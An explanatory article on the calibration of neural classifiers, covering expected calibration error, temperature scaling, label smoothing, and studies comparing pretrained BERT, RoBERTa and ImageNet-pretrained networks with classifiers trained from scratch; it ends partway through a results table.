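# Pretraining as a source of calibration in fine-tuned classifiers

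## Calibration, pretraining and fine-tuning

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into a fixed set of labels, such as film reviews into positive and negative. Most classifiers of the past decade are neural networks, which output a probability along with each label. Calibration is how closely these probabilities match the share of labels that are correct. It matters when people act on the probabilities. For example, a hospital might let software handle the scans it labels with 99% probability and send the rest to a doctor, which is sensible only if the 99% labels are wrong about once in a hundred.

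Before 2018, researchers mostly trained text classifiers from scratch, starting from random weights and using only the labelled examples of one task. That year, Google's BERT popularised training a network on a large body of general text (pretraining) and then training it a little further on the task (fine-tuning). Between 2019 and 2023, several groups found that fine-tuned classifiers were often better calibrated than classifiers trained from scratch, most clearly on data unlike their training data. On such data, *Calibration of Pre-trained Transformers* (Desai and Durrett, 2020) reported calibration errors up to 3.5 times lower. It is still unclear how much of this improvement comes from pretraining itself, because pretrained classifiers also make fewer mistakes, and a classifier that is right 95% of the time cannot be overconfident by more than 5 percentage points on average.

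### Confidence and calibration

The last layer of a neural classifier outputs one number per label, a score (the technical word is "logit") that can be positive or negative and has no fixed range. A function named the softmax turns the scores into probabilities. For K labels with scores z₁ to z_K, the probability of label k is

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{e^{z_1} + \dots + e^{z_K}}$$

The classifier predicts the label with the highest probability, and that probability is its confidence. With two labels and scores of 2 and 0, the first label's probability is e² / (e² + e⁰) = 7.39 / (7.39 + 1), so the classifier predicts it with 88% confidence.

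The standard definition of calibration for neural networks comes from Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*. Write Ŷ for the predicted label, Y for the true one and P̂ for the confidence. The classifier has perfect calibration if

$$P(\hat{Y} = Y \mid \hat{P} = p) = p \quad \text{for every } p \text{ between 0 and 1}$$

A classifier is perfectly calibrated if 70% of the predictions it makes with 70% confidence are right, and the same holds at every other confidence level. It is overconfident where its confidence exceeds its accuracy and underconfident where its confidence is lower.

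Calibration is a property of a set of predictions, because no single outcome can show that 70% was the right probability to assign. It therefore depends on the data, and the same network can be well calibrated on one test set and poorly calibrated on another.

The definition covers only the top label, which is a limitation. *Measuring Calibration in Deep Learning* (Nixon, Dusenberry et al., 2019) gives the example of a physician who also cares about the second or third most likely disease. Stricter definitions cover every label's probability, but most studies of pretrained classifiers use the top-label one.

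### Expected calibration error

Nobody can compute that conditional probability exactly from a finite test set, since hardly any two predictions have precisely the same confidence. The usual way round this is to put predictions of similar confidence into groups ("bins") and compare averages. Expected calibration error, or ECE, is the gap between accuracy and average confidence in each bin, averaged over the bins with larger bins counting for more:

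$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n} \, \big| \text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m) \big|$$

Here n is the number of predictions, M the number of bins, |B_m| the number of predictions in bin m, and acc and conf the bin's accuracy and average confidence. Suppose a classifier makes 1,000 predictions that fall into three bins:

| Predictions | Average confidence | Accuracy | Gap (points) | Share of all predictions | Contribution (points) |
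|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 95% | 90% | 5 | 0.5 | 2.5 |
| 300 | 80% | 80% | 0 | 0.3 | 0 |
| 200 | 60% | 50% | 10 | 0.2 | 2.0 |

The ECE is 4.5 percentage points. Subtracting overall accuracy (79%) from average confidence (83.5%) gives the same answer here because every gap is in the same direction. If the classifier had been underconfident in one of the bins, that bin's gap would have reduced this difference but still added to the ECE.

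A classifier can have a low ECE and still be inaccurate. Pavlovic (2025), in *Understanding Model Calibration*, describes a set of ten pictures, seven of them cats. A program that always answers "cat" with 70% confidence has an ECE of zero, even though its answer does not depend on the picture. ECE is therefore useful only alongside accuracy, and comparing two classifiers with very different accuracies requires particular care.

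ECE also depends on the choice of bins. Pavlovic sorts nine predictions into five bins of equal width and gets 10.4 points. Ten bins give 17.6 points for the same predictions, or 23.6 if the prediction with exactly 70% confidence goes into the bin above instead of the bin below. These differences shrink with thousands of predictions but do not disappear. *Rescaling confidence* (2026) reports ECE for GPT-5.2, a large language model, on a standard multiple-choice knowledge test, and the values with 10 and 20 bins have a relative difference of up to about 13%. The model often reports the same few confidence values, such as 95 and 100, so a small shift in a bin's edge can move many predictions at once.

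Errors can also cancel within a bin. If half the predictions in a bin have 91% confidence and are always right, and the other half have 99% confidence and are right 91% of the time, the bin's average confidence is 95% and its accuracy is 95.5%. The measured gap is half a percentage point, although the two halves are off by nine and eight points. Nixon and colleagues point out that modern networks make most predictions with very high confidence, so one or two bins often contribute nearly all of the ECE. They also found that changing how calibration is measured could change the ranking of methods. Using more bins reduces cancellation but leaves fewer predictions in each, which makes each bin's accuracy noisier. Every choice of bins involves this tradeoff, and *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (2026) notes that no estimator can reliably recover a closely related version of ECE (with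 squared gaps) from finite data without further assumptions.

Studies of pretrained classifiers binned predictions differently. Guo and colleagues used 15 bins, and Desai and Durrett used 10. *A Close Look into the Calibration of Pre-trained Language Models* (Chen, Yuan and colleagues, 2022) used 100 bins with an equal number of predictions in each. Comparisons within one study are fairly safe, but a one-point difference between two studies means very little.

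### From a pretrained network to a classifier

*BERT* (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018) set out the procedure that most later calibration studies follow. The pretraining corpus was unlabelled and contained about 3.3 billion words, 800 million from books and 2.5 billion from English Wikipedia. The main task was masked language modelling, which is predicting hidden words in a text.

The program picks 15% of the tokens (words or pieces of words) at random. If it picks "hairy" in "my dog is hairy", it replaces the word with a mask marker 80% of the time, replaces it with a random word 10% of the time ("my dog is apple"), and leaves it alone the other 10%. The network then outputs a probability for every entry in a vocabulary of 30,000 tokens and is trained to give a high probability to "hairy". Since any word it sees might be a random replacement, the network has to build a useful representation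 of every word from the words on both sides. BERT was also trained to predict whether the second of two passages followed the first in the source.

Both stages of training use cross-entropy loss, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the right answer. The loss is zero if that probability is 100%, 0.69 if it is 50%, and 4.6 if it is 1%. Training adjusts the weights to reduce the average loss.

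Fine-tuning starts from the pretrained weights and adds an output layer. Each input to BERT begins with a special marker, and the network's final representation of that marker, a list of 768 numbers in the smaller version, stands for the whole text. The new layer computes a score for each label from those numbers. A task with three labels therefore adds 2,304 weights to the 110 million from pretraining. Fine-tuning then adjusts all the weights on the labelled examples, typically over two to four epochs (passes through the data). Devlin and colleagues needed four days on 16 of Google's specialised chips to pretrain the small version, and at most an hour on a single cloud machine to fine-tune it for a task. RoBERTa, the other network used often in this literature, has the same size and design as the small BERT but was pretrained on a larger corpus for more steps.

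Pretraining and fine-tuning use the same loss but different kinds of targets. Many words could follow "my dog is", and a network that put all its probability on one of them would have a high loss whenever a different word came next, so pretraining rewards spreading probability over the plausible words. In fine-tuning, each example has one label, and the network trains on the same example two to four times. The effect of this repetition on confidence is easiest to see in networks with no pretraining.

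### Why networks trained from scratch became overconfident

Small neural networks of the 2000s were typically well calibrated, at least on tasks with two labels. Guo and colleagues found that the networks of the 2010s were not. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, they trained a five-layer network designed in 1998 and a 110-layer network designed in 2016. The older network misclassified 45% of the test images and had an ECE of 4.9 points. The newer one misclassified only 28% but had an ECE of 16.5 points. Networks for classifying text were also poorly calibrated, with an ECE of 8.0 points on news articles and 6.6 on film reviews, for instance.

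Their explanation is that once a network classifies nearly all its training examples correctly, it can still reduce the cross-entropy by becoming more confident about them. *Mitigating Neural Network Overconfidence with Logit Normalization* (Wei, Xie and colleagues, 2022) shows that multiplying all the scores for an input by the same constant greater than 1 leaves the prediction unchanged, because the order of the scores stays the same, but raises the softmax probability of the top label. If that label is correct, the loss falls, so training keeps enlarging the scores on examples the network already classifies correctly.

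In a simple example, a network chooses between two labels and scores every input at 2 for one label and 0 for the other. Its predictions are all correct on the training set and 80% correct on new data. The table shows what happens when further training does nothing except double and then triple the scores.

| Scores | Confidence | Loss on training examples (100% right) | Loss on new examples (80% right) | ECE on new examples (points) |
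|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 and 0 | 88.1% | 0.127 | 0.527 | 8.1 |
| 4 and 0 | 98.2% | 0.018 | 0.818 | 18.2 |
| 6 and 0 | 99.8% | 0.002 | 1.202 | 19.8 |

The training loss keeps falling towards zero but never reaches it, so it can always be reduced further. No prediction changes in either column, so accuracy on new data stays at 80%, but the loss there more than doubles because each confident mistake adds more to it than before.

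Guo and colleagues saw something close to this when they trained a 110-layer network on CIFAR-100. Partway through training, its loss on test images reached a minimum and began to rise, while its test error kept falling, from 29% to 27%. They interpreted this as overfitting that affected the network's probabilities but not its error rate. They also found that calibration got worse as networks grew deeper and wider, and that it kept improving with stronger weight decay (a penalty on large weights) well past the point where accuracy was best. Both findings fit the account, since a bigger network can fit its training set more completely and a penalty on weights limits how large the scores grow. They said they could not claim causation.

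Later work mostly supports this account. In *Too Sharp, Too Sure*, Morosini, Gjika and colleagues (2026) tracked expected calibration error (ECE) throughout training on small image tasks. With the Muon optimiser, training ECE fell almost to zero while test ECE stayed high. They attribute the gap to the very large score margins Muon produces. However, *The Well-Tempered Classifier* (Mattei and Loureiro, 2026) points to theoretical results for simpler models in which calibration does not steadily worsen as the number of parameters grows.

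The argument does not require random starting weights. A fine-tuned network is trained on the same loss, and once it fits its examples, it can still lower that loss by becoming more confident. Two of the image classifiers that Guo and colleagues tested had started from weights pretrained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and their ECEs were 9.2 points (bird species) and 4.3 points (makes of car). Chen and colleagues saw confidence keep rising after accuracy had levelled off in fine-tuned RoBERTa and in T5, another pretrained language model. If pretrained text classifiers are better calibrated than the account predicts, the reason must be where fine-tuning starts or how soon it stops.

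### Temperature scaling and label smoothing

If overconfidence comes largely from scores that are too big, shrinking them should help. Temperature scaling divides every score by one positive number T, the temperature, before the softmax. Scores of 2 and 0 give 88% confidence; at T = 2 they become 1 and 0 and give 73%. A temperature below 1 raises confidence instead. Division by a positive number keeps the scores in order, so the predictions and the accuracy stay the same. Mattei and Loureiro prove that no other linear adjustment of the scores has this property in general.

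The temperature T is fitted on held-out data, meaning labelled examples not used in training, usually by choosing the value that gives the lowest cross-entropy. In the example above, with scores of 4 and 0 and 80% accuracy on new data, the best T is about 2.9, which brings confidence down to 80%. Cross-entropy can correct the overconfidence it caused in training because a single number fitted to fresh data has hardly any room to overfit, whereas millions of weights can fit the quirks of a training set. The method can still fail on a very small held-out set. If the classifier happens to make no mistakes there, the loss keeps falling as T approaches zero, so the procedure pushes confidence toward 100%. A simple safeguard is to reject any T below 1.

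Temperature scaling works well for such a crude method. Guo and colleagues used a single temperature to reduce the 110-layer network's ECE on CIFAR-100 from 16.5 points to 1.3, and the more flexible corrections they tried generally did no better. The statistician David Cox used the same one-parameter adjustment in 1958 to test whether a set of probability forecasts was calibrated, and it is now a standard option in the machine-learning library scikit-learn. Temperature scaling also matters for judging whether pretraining improves calibration. If two classifiers differ in ECE before temperature scaling but hardly at all afterwards, they differed mostly in the size of their scores, which anyone with a few hundred or a few thousand held-out labels could have corrected.

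Label smoothing is applied earlier, during training. Ordinary targets give the correct label a probability of 1 and the others 0. Label smoothing moves a small share α of that probability to the wrong labels, split equally, so with K labels the correct one gets 1 − α and each of the others gets α / (K − 1). With three labels and α = 0.1, the target changes from [1, 0, 0] to [0.9, 0.05, 0.05]. *On the Effects of Transformer Size on In- and Out-of-Domain Calibration* (Dan and Roth, 2021) uses α = 0.1, as do Desai and Durrett.

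With label smoothing, the loss no longer keeps falling as the correct label's score grows. With two labels and a target of 90% and 10%, the loss is lowest when the confidence is exactly 90%, at scores of about 2.2 and 0. Going from 2 and 0 to 4 and 0 now raises the loss on a correct example from 0.33 to 0.42. However, smoothing pulls confidence towards 90% regardless of the classifier's accuracy. A classifier that is right 98% of the time will tend to be underconfident, and one that is right 60% of the time will still be overconfident, though less than it would have been without smoothing. Smoothing can therefore help on hard data and hurt on easy data, so a single ECE figure for it is of little use without knowing the test set.

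### In-domain, out-of-domain and out-of-distribution data

Temperature scaling, as Guo and colleagues framed it, assumes that the training, held-out and test data come from the same source. In practice they often do not, and much of the case for pretraining depends on how well calibrated models are when the sources differ.

In-domain test data come from the same source as the fine-tuning data. For example, researchers often fine-tune a classifier on one part of the Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus (SNLI) and test it on another. Each item in SNLI is a pair of sentences, and the classifier has to decide whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither.

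Out-of-domain data have the same task and labels as the training data but come from a different source. For example, a classifier fine-tuned on SNLI can be applied to MNLI, which contains similar sentence pairs from several kinds of writing. Each pair still has a correct label, so accuracy and ECE can both be measured, but the classifier usually makes more mistakes than it does on SNLI. If it is well calibrated, its confidence drops along with its accuracy. A temperature chosen on SNLI may not be right for MNLI.

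Out-of-distribution data do not belong to the classifier's task. Wei and colleagues trained a network on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of ten kinds of animal and vehicle, and then showed it pictures of house numbers. None of the ten labels is right for a house number, yet in one of their examples the network gave a label nearly 100% confidence. Accuracy on such inputs is always zero, so calibration in the ordinary sense has little to measure. The classifier's scores instead need to differ enough between familiar and foreign inputs to flag the foreign ones, which is the problem of out-of-distribution detection.

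## Pretrained classifiers compared with classifiers trained from scratch

The evidence that pretraining improves calibration comes mainly from two studies, one of image classifiers in 2019 and one of text classifiers in 2020. In both, the pretrained classifiers had lower calibration errors on most of the test sets. But these classifiers also differed from the ones trained from scratch in other ways, so it is hard to say how much of the improvement pretraining caused.

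### The dispute over ImageNet pretraining

By 2018, computer vision researchers routinely started from a network pretrained on ImageNet. In *Rethinking ImageNet Pre-training*, He, Girshick and Dollár (2018) questioned whether this was necessary. They trained an object detector on COCO, a set of about 118,000 labelled images, once starting from ImageNet weights and once from random weights. They scored each version by average precision, which runs from 0 to 100 and is higher when the detector finds more of the objects and raises fewer false alarms.

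After 180,000 training steps, the pretrained system scored 40.3 and the one trained from scratch scored 36.8. After 540,000 steps they were about level, at 41.1 for the pretrained system and 41.3 for the other. Kaiming He and colleagues concluded that pretraining speeds up training but does not necessarily reduce overfitting or improve the final result. The same held when they trained on only a tenth of COCO.

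They also warned that short training schedules make such comparisons unfair. A network that starts from random weights has to learn to recognise edges and textures, which a pretrained network has already learned from about 100 passes through 1.28 million photographs. Stopping both after the same short time will therefore underestimate the one trained from scratch.

Average precision depends on how a system ranks its detections by confidence, not on whether the confidence values are right, so a badly overconfident system can score as well as a calibrated one.

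### Calibration of image classifiers

Hendrycks, Lee and Mazeika (2019), in *Using Pre-Training Can Improve Model Robustness and Uncertainty*, argued that pretraining improves other things even though it may add little accuracy. In one test, they compared a pretrained network with one trained from scratch, both trained to resist small changes that an attacker makes to photographs to cause mistakes. Each network classified about 87% of unaltered CIFAR-10 photographs correctly. On the altered photographs, the pretrained network was right 57.4% of the time and the network trained from scratch was right 45.8% of the time.

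Hendrycks and colleagues tested calibration with 40-layer Wide ResNets, a standard design for classifying images. They pretrained the networks to sort shrunken ImageNet photographs into 1,000 classes, then fine-tuned them on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 or Tiny ImageNet. Tiny ImageNet contains photographs from 200 ImageNet classes, so they removed those classes from the pretraining data for that dataset. They compared the fine-tuned networks with networks of the same design that started from random weights.

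They reported two measures of calibration error. The mean absolute error is ECE with bins that adapt to the data. The root mean square (RMS) error squares each bin's gap before averaging and takes the square root at the end:

$$\text{RMS} = \sqrt{\sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n} \big( \text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m) \big)^2}$$

RMS calibration error squares the gaps between confidence and accuracy, so it gives large gaps more weight than expected calibration error (ECE) does. For a classifier with gaps of 5, 0 and 10 points on 50%, 30% and 20% of its predictions, ECE is 4.5 points and RMS calibration error is 5.7.

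| Dataset | Mean absolute error, from scratch | Mean absolute error, pretrained | RMS error, from scratch | RMS error, pretrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 2.9 | 1.2 | 6.4 | 2.9 |
| CIFAR-100 | 10.3 | 2.5 | 13.3 | 3.6 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 7.0 | 2.9 | 8.5 | 4.2 |

Pretraining at least halved both errors on every dataset. The largest improvement was on CIFAR-100, which has ten times as many classes as CIFAR-10 and a tenth as many training images per class.

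CIFAR-10 and ImageNet overlap (both contain many pictures of dogs, for example), so the benefit of pretraining on ImageNet might come from having already seen similar labelled images. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore repeated the CIFAR-10 experiment with a network pretrained on Places365, a set of photographs of scenes such as kitchens and beaches. The RMS error was 3.1, compared with 2.9 after pretraining on ImageNet and 6.4 without pretraining. The improvement thus does not depend much on the subject of the pretraining photographs.

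Practice at spreading probability over several right answers cannot explain the improved calibration in these results. Masked language modelling trains a network to spread probability over several plausible words, but ImageNet pretraining does not, because each photograph has one correct label, just as in fine-tuning.

### The difference in training time

Hendrycks and colleagues trained the from-scratch networks for 100 epochs with dropout. They fine-tuned the pretrained networks without dropout, for only 10 epochs on CIFAR and 20 on Tiny ImageNet. The learning rate for fine-tuning was 0.001, compared with 0.1 for the from-scratch networks in the paper's experiments with wrong labels.

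A network trained for 100 epochs has far more opportunity to become overconfident than one trained for 10 epochs with small steps. He et al. had worried that networks trained from scratch would stop too early to reach their best accuracy, but for calibration the concern is that they might train long enough to become overconfident.

Stopping the from-scratch networks after 10 epochs would have been a poor control, since they would still have been making many avoidable mistakes. The paper could have fine-tuned the pretrained networks for 100 epochs, or recorded the calibration error of both kinds of network at every epoch and compared them at equal accuracy. Either experiment would have been more informative, but the paper includes neither.

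Pretraining may improve calibration partly by shortening the training that follows. When Hendrycks and colleagues trained a network from scratch with 60% of the training labels wrong, it eventually memorised the wrong labels, and its accuracy on new images fell. They suggested pretraining as a remedy because a pretrained network needs only a short period of fine-tuning and so has less time to memorise wrong labels.

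The results support the claim that pretraining followed by short fine-tuning produces better calibration than long training from scratch, but they do not separate the effect of the starting weights from that of the short training. Someone who only wants a calibrated classifier can ignore this distinction, since people normally use pretrained networks with short fine-tuning.

Hendrycks and colleagues reported that temperature scaling lowered the pretrained network's RMS calibration error on Tiny ImageNet from 4.15 to 3.55, but they gave no corresponding figure for the network trained from scratch. Comparing the two would have shown whether the networks differed mainly in the scale of their logits.

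### Detecting foreign images

Hendrycks and colleagues also tested whether the networks were less confident about images from outside the task. They measured this with AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a network is less confident about a randomly chosen outside image than about a randomly chosen test photograph from the task. A network that cannot tell the two apart scores 50%, and a perfect detector scores 100%.

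Averaged over eight kinds of foreign image, pretraining raised AUROC from 91.5% to 94.5% on CIFAR-10, from 69.4% to 83.1% on CIFAR-100, and from 71.8% to 73.9% on Tiny ImageNet. The CIFAR-100 result is the most striking, but the improvement varied greatly with the kind of image:

| Foreign images shown to CIFAR-100 networks | AUROC, from scratch (%) | AUROC, pretrained (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise (random static) | 48.8 | 96.5 |
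| Rademacher noise (random static with only two values) | 52.3 | 98.8 |
| Blobs (generated shapes) | 85.9 | 89.6 |
| Textures | 73.5 | 79.7 |
| House numbers | 74.5 | 79.6 |
| Places365 (scenes) | 74.1 | 74.6 |
| LSUN (scenes) | 70.5 | 70.9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 75.5 | 75.3 |
| Average | 69.4 | 83.1 |

The networks trained from scratch were about as confident about random static as about real photographs. Pretraining fixed this almost completely. The two kinds of static account for about 85% of the rise in the average, which would have risen only from 75.7% to 78.3% without them. Pretraining made almost no difference on the two sets of scenes and on CIFAR-10, which are ordinary photographs and so the hardest to recognise as foreign.

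Results on the other datasets were also uneven. With CIFAR-10 networks, pretraining improved detection of all eight kinds of out-of-distribution image. On Tiny ImageNet, it worsened detection of four of the eight, and detection of blobs fell from 76.2% to 69.5%.

Pretraining cut the CIFAR-100 networks' calibration error to about a quarter but did not make them better at telling CIFAR-100 photographs from CIFAR-10 ones. Calibration depends on the size of the confidence values, whereas AUROC, the measure of detection, depends only on their order. Lowering a network's confidence everywhere could therefore improve its calibration and hardly affect its ability to detect images from other datasets.

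### BERT and RoBERTa against older text classifiers

Desai and Durrett asked the same question about text and included test data from outside the training domain. They compared BERT and RoBERTa, which have about 110 million weights each, with two older models. Decomposable Attention (DA) has 382,000 weights, and the Enhanced Sequential Inference Model (ESIM) has 4 million. Both older models match the words of one sentence with the words of another and use LSTMs, networks that read a text one word at a time.

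They fine-tuned BERT and RoBERTa for at most three epochs, stopping earlier if results on held-out data called for it, and did no other tuning. Each classifier learned one of three tasks and then faced test data from its own source and from a different one:

- Inference: judging how one sentence relates to another, with SNLI for training and MNLI as the out-of-domain data.
- Paraphrase: deciding whether two sentences mean the same. The training data were pairs of questions from the website Quora (QQP) and the out-of-domain data were pairs of tweets (TwitterPPDB).
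- Commonsense reasoning: choosing the most plausible of four continuations of a text. The training data came from SWAG and the out-of-domain data from HellaSWAG, a harder set built to exploit the weaknesses of pretrained models.

The results below are averages over five training runs, with ECE in percentage points.

| Task (in-domain / out-of-domain) | Classifier | ECE in-domain | ECE out-of-domain | Accuracy in-domain | Accuracy out-of-domain |
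|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI / MNLI | DA | 1.02 | 8.79 | 84.63 | 57.12 |
| | ESIM | 1.33 | 12.78 | 88.32 | 60.91 |
| | BERT | 2.54 | 7.03 | 90.04 | 73.52 |
| | RoBERTa | 1.93 | 3.62 | 91.23 | 78.79 |
| QQP / TwitterPPDB | DA | 3.37 | 9.79 | 85.85 | 83.36 |
| | ESIM | 3.65 | 8.38 | 87.75 | 84.00 |
| | BERT | 2.71 | 8.51 | 90.27 | 87.63 |
| | RoBERTa | 2.33 | 9.55 | 91.11 | 86.72 |
| SWAG / HellaSWAG | DA | 5.98 | 40.37 | 46.80 | 32.48 |
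| | ESIM | 7.01 | 19.57 | 52.09 | 32.08 |
| | BERT | 2.49 | 12.62 | 79.40 | 34.48 |
| | RoBERTa | 1.76 | 11.93 | 82.45 | 41.68 |

The claim that calibration error was up to 3.5 times lower comes from a single comparison on MNLI, between ESIM (ECE 12.78) and RoBERTa (3.62). This is the largest out-of-domain difference. On the same data, BERT's calibration error was only 1.8 times lower than ESIM's and 1.25 times lower than DA's. RoBERTa was also far more accurate than ESIM on MNLI, which may explain part of the difference in their calibration.

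The older classifiers were sometimes better calibrated. On SNLI, DA and ESIM both had lower ECE than BERT and RoBERTa, by at most 1.5 points. On TwitterPPDB, ESIM's ECE was 0.13 points lower than BERT's and 1.17 points lower than RoBERTa's. Across the six test sets, the pretrained network had the lower ECE in 18 of the 24 comparisons between a pretrained network and an older one.

The pretrained classifiers had the clearest advantage on SWAG, where the older classifiers had low accuracy as well as poor calibration. HellaSWAG was hard for every classifier. The best was right 42% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing. DA was right about a third of the time on HellaSWAG, and its ECE of 40 points means that its average confidence could have been as high as 73%.

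Desai and Durrett were surprised that BERT and RoBERTa were so well calibrated, because Guo, Pleiss and colleagues had found in 2017 that larger networks tend to be worse calibrated. Desai and Durrett's older classifiers followed this pattern in-domain. ESIM, which has about ten times as many weights as DA, was more accurate but had a slightly higher ECE on all three tasks. BERT and RoBERTa have more than 25 times as many weights as ESIM, yet they had a lower ECE on two of the three tasks.

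The out-of-domain results are less stable than two decimal places suggest. Desai and Durrett split each dataset's development set in half, used one half for testing, and reported the results on the other half for BERT and RoBERTa in an appendix. Most of the paired numbers differ by a point or two. On HellaSWAG they differ much more:

| HellaSWAG | Accuracy, test half | Accuracy, development half | ECE, test half | ECE, development half |
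|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 34.48 | 38.01 | 12.62 | 2.24 |
| RoBERTa | 41.68 | 59.03 | 11.93 | 5.71 |

The two HellaSWAG halves contain about 5,000 examples each. A random split would rarely make accuracy differ by more than two or three points between them, but RoBERTa's differs by 17. The halves must therefore contain different kinds of example, perhaps because the file was in some order when it was split. BERT's calibration error is 2 points on one half and 13 on the other, so a single ECE on this dataset is weak evidence of how well a model is calibrated.

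RoBERTa always had lower in-domain ECE than BERT on the test halves, but the same appendix reports the reverse on the development half of SWAG, where BERT had an ECE of 2.51 and RoBERTa 3.02.

### Recalibrating BERT and RoBERTa

Desai and Durrett then tried to improve the calibration of BERT and RoBERTa with temperature scaling and with label smoothing. For temperature scaling, they tested every temperature from 0.01 to 5 in steps of 0.01 and chose the one with the lowest calibration error on held-out in-domain data. The table gives the ECE in each case.

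| Classifier and method | SNLI | QQP | SWAG | MNLI | TwitterPPDB | HellaSWAG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, ordinary training | 2.54 | 2.71 | 2.49 | 7.03 | 8.51 | 12.62 |
| BERT, ordinary training + temperature scaling | 1.14 | 0.97 | 0.85 | 3.61 | 7.15 | 12.83 |
| BERT, label smoothing | 7.12 | 6.33 | 10.01 | 3.74 | 6.30 | 5.73 |
| BERT, label smoothing + temperature scaling | 8.37 | 8.16 | 10.89 | 4.05 | 5.78 | 5.34 |
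| RoBERTa, ordinary training | 1.93 | 2.33 | 1.76 | 3.62 | 9.55 | 11.93 |
| RoBERTa, ordinary training + temperature scaling | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.76 | 1.46 | 7.86 | 11.22 |
| RoBERTa, label smoothing | 6.38 | 6.11 | 8.81 | 4.50 | 8.91 | 2.14 |
| RoBERTa, label smoothing + temperature scaling | 8.70 | 8.69 | 11.40 | 5.93 | 5.31 | 2.23 |

On in-domain data, temperature scaling after ordinary training brought every expected calibration error (ECE) to about 1 point or less. The fitted temperatures were between 0.99 and 1.39, so the scores needed only a small correction.

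On out-of-domain data, temperature scaling roughly halved calibration error on MNLI but had little effect on TwitterPPDB and almost none on HellaSWAG. Desai and Durrett found that the best temperatures for MNLI were 1.41 for BERT and 1.25 for RoBERTa, not far from the in-domain values, while those for TwitterPPDB and HellaSWAG were between 2.8 and 3.6. Finding these temperatures requires labelled examples from the new domain, which people often do not have.

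Label smoothing lowered out-of-domain ECE in five of six cases, the exception being RoBERTa on MNLI. On HellaSWAG, RoBERTa's ECE fell from 11.93 to 2.14. But smoothing raised in-domain ECE by between 3.6 and 7.5 points, probably because it pulls confidence towards 90%, which makes a classifier underconfident on easy examples. A user would therefore need to know in advance whether the data will resemble the training set.

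In the table, temperature scaling increased the in-domain error of the smoothed classifiers in all six cases. If smoothing made them underconfident in-domain, a temperature below 1 should have helped by raising their confidence. The search could also have left the temperature at 1, which changes nothing, so an increase of one or two points is odd. Desai and Durrett noted that temperature scaling often hurt smoothed models but did not explain why.

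### Other differences between the text classifiers

A perfect test of pretraining would train the same network twice on the same data, once from pretrained weights and once from random weights. The networks that Desai and Durrett compared differ in several ways besides pretraining.

Besides pretraining, the most obvious difference between the two groups of classifiers is design. BERT and RoBERTa are transformers, a kind of network that relates all the words of a text to one another at once, while the older classifiers use LSTMs. BERT is also about 27 times as large as ESIM and nearly 300 times as large as DA. If larger networks tend to be more overconfident, as the 2017 results suggested, BERT and RoBERTa's size should have made their calibration worse, which would make their advantage more impressive. But the 2017 results came from networks trained from scratch, and these experiments don't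 show how a transformer trained from scratch would have done.

Training time may also be a factor, as with the image classifiers. BERT and RoBERTa trained for no more than three epochs, and the paper does not report how long DA and ESIM trained.

DA and ESIM also had some pretraining. Their first layer uses GloVe word vectors, which are lists of numbers that represent words and were computed beforehand from a large body of text. A word's GloVe vector is the same in every context, so "bank" has one vector for both rivers and money. The rest of each classifier starts from random weights. The comparison is therefore between a little pretraining and a lot, which probably makes the measured benefit of pretraining smaller than it would be against classifiers with none.

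The comparison between BERT and RoBERTa avoids some of these problems, because the two differ mainly in how much pretraining they had. RoBERTa, which had more pretraining, had the lower ECE on five of the six test halves. Some of the difference may come from fine-tuning, since Desai and Durrett trained RoBERTa with half BERT's learning rate and added weight decay, which had improved calibration in earlier image classifiers.

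They also applied temperature scaling only to BERT and RoBERTa. With the same correction, DA and ESIM might have had in-domain calibration errors as low as 1 point, and ESIM's error on MNLI might have fallen as sharply as BERT's did. So neither this study nor the one on images can show that pretraining improves calibration more than fitting a single temperature does.

Ulmer, Frellsen and Hardmeier (2022), in *Exploring Predictive Uncertainty and Calibration in NLP*, later repeated the comparison in three languages. They wanted to include transformers trained from scratch, but their datasets were too small. They instead compared several fine-tuned versions of BERT with several kinds of LSTM trained from scratch. The tasks were sorting voice commands by intention in English, finding names in news text in Danish, and labelling words by part of speech in Finnish.

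Ulmer and colleagues concluded that BERT models generally had lower calibration errors, in line with Desai and Durrett. They measured error with a variant of ECE that adapts its bins to the data and ranges from 0 to 1. The strongest case was English, where a plain LSTM and one version of BERT were both right 79% of the time, but the LSTM's error was 0.49 and BERT's was 0.00. The LSTM spread its probability far too widely, and covering 95% of it took an average of 144 labels, compared with 1.5 for BERT.

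In Danish the result was different. The plain LSTM had an error of 0.16 on news and 0.10 on tweets, which were the out-of-domain data. The two versions of BERT that had learned the task had errors of about 0.20 on news and 0.22 on tweets. (A third version had lower errors than the LSTM, but it labelled only 22% of the words correctly.)

Ulmer and colleagues also checked whether the classifiers were less certain about words they did badly on. They measured this with Kendall's tau, a correlation between two rankings that is 1 if the rankings agree completely and 0 if they are unrelated. For the better of the two working BERT versions, tau was 0.56 on Danish news but only 0.25 on tweets. For the plain LSTM, it was 0.50 on news and 0.47 on tweets. In-domain, BERT's uncertainty was a better guide to its mistakes than the LSTM's was, but out-of-domain it was a worse one. This property is different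 from calibration, but both matter because people want to know which predictions to check.

### Fine-tuned classifiers judged on their own

*An Overview of Uncertainty Calibration for Text Classification* (Guo, Pasunuru and Bansal, 2021) seems to reach the opposite conclusion, that fine-tuned language models are usually not well calibrated without further correction, especially on out-of-domain data.

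They fine-tuned RoBERTa on the classification tasks of GLUE, a standard collection of English language tests. Like Desai and Durrett, they used 10 bins and tested on half of the validation data. They also tried a version of temperature scaling that predicts a temperature for each input.

| Task | Accuracy (%) | ECE | ECE after temperature scaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (sentiment of film reviews) | 93.1 | 5.5 | 3.4 |
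| CoLA (whether a sentence is grammatical) | 80.3 | 11.5 | 8.2 |
| MNLI (inference) | 87.2 | 6.3 | 3.9 |
| MRPC (paraphrase) | 86.8 | 5.2 | 4.2 |
| QQP (paraphrase) | 91.0 | 4.2 | 1.7 |
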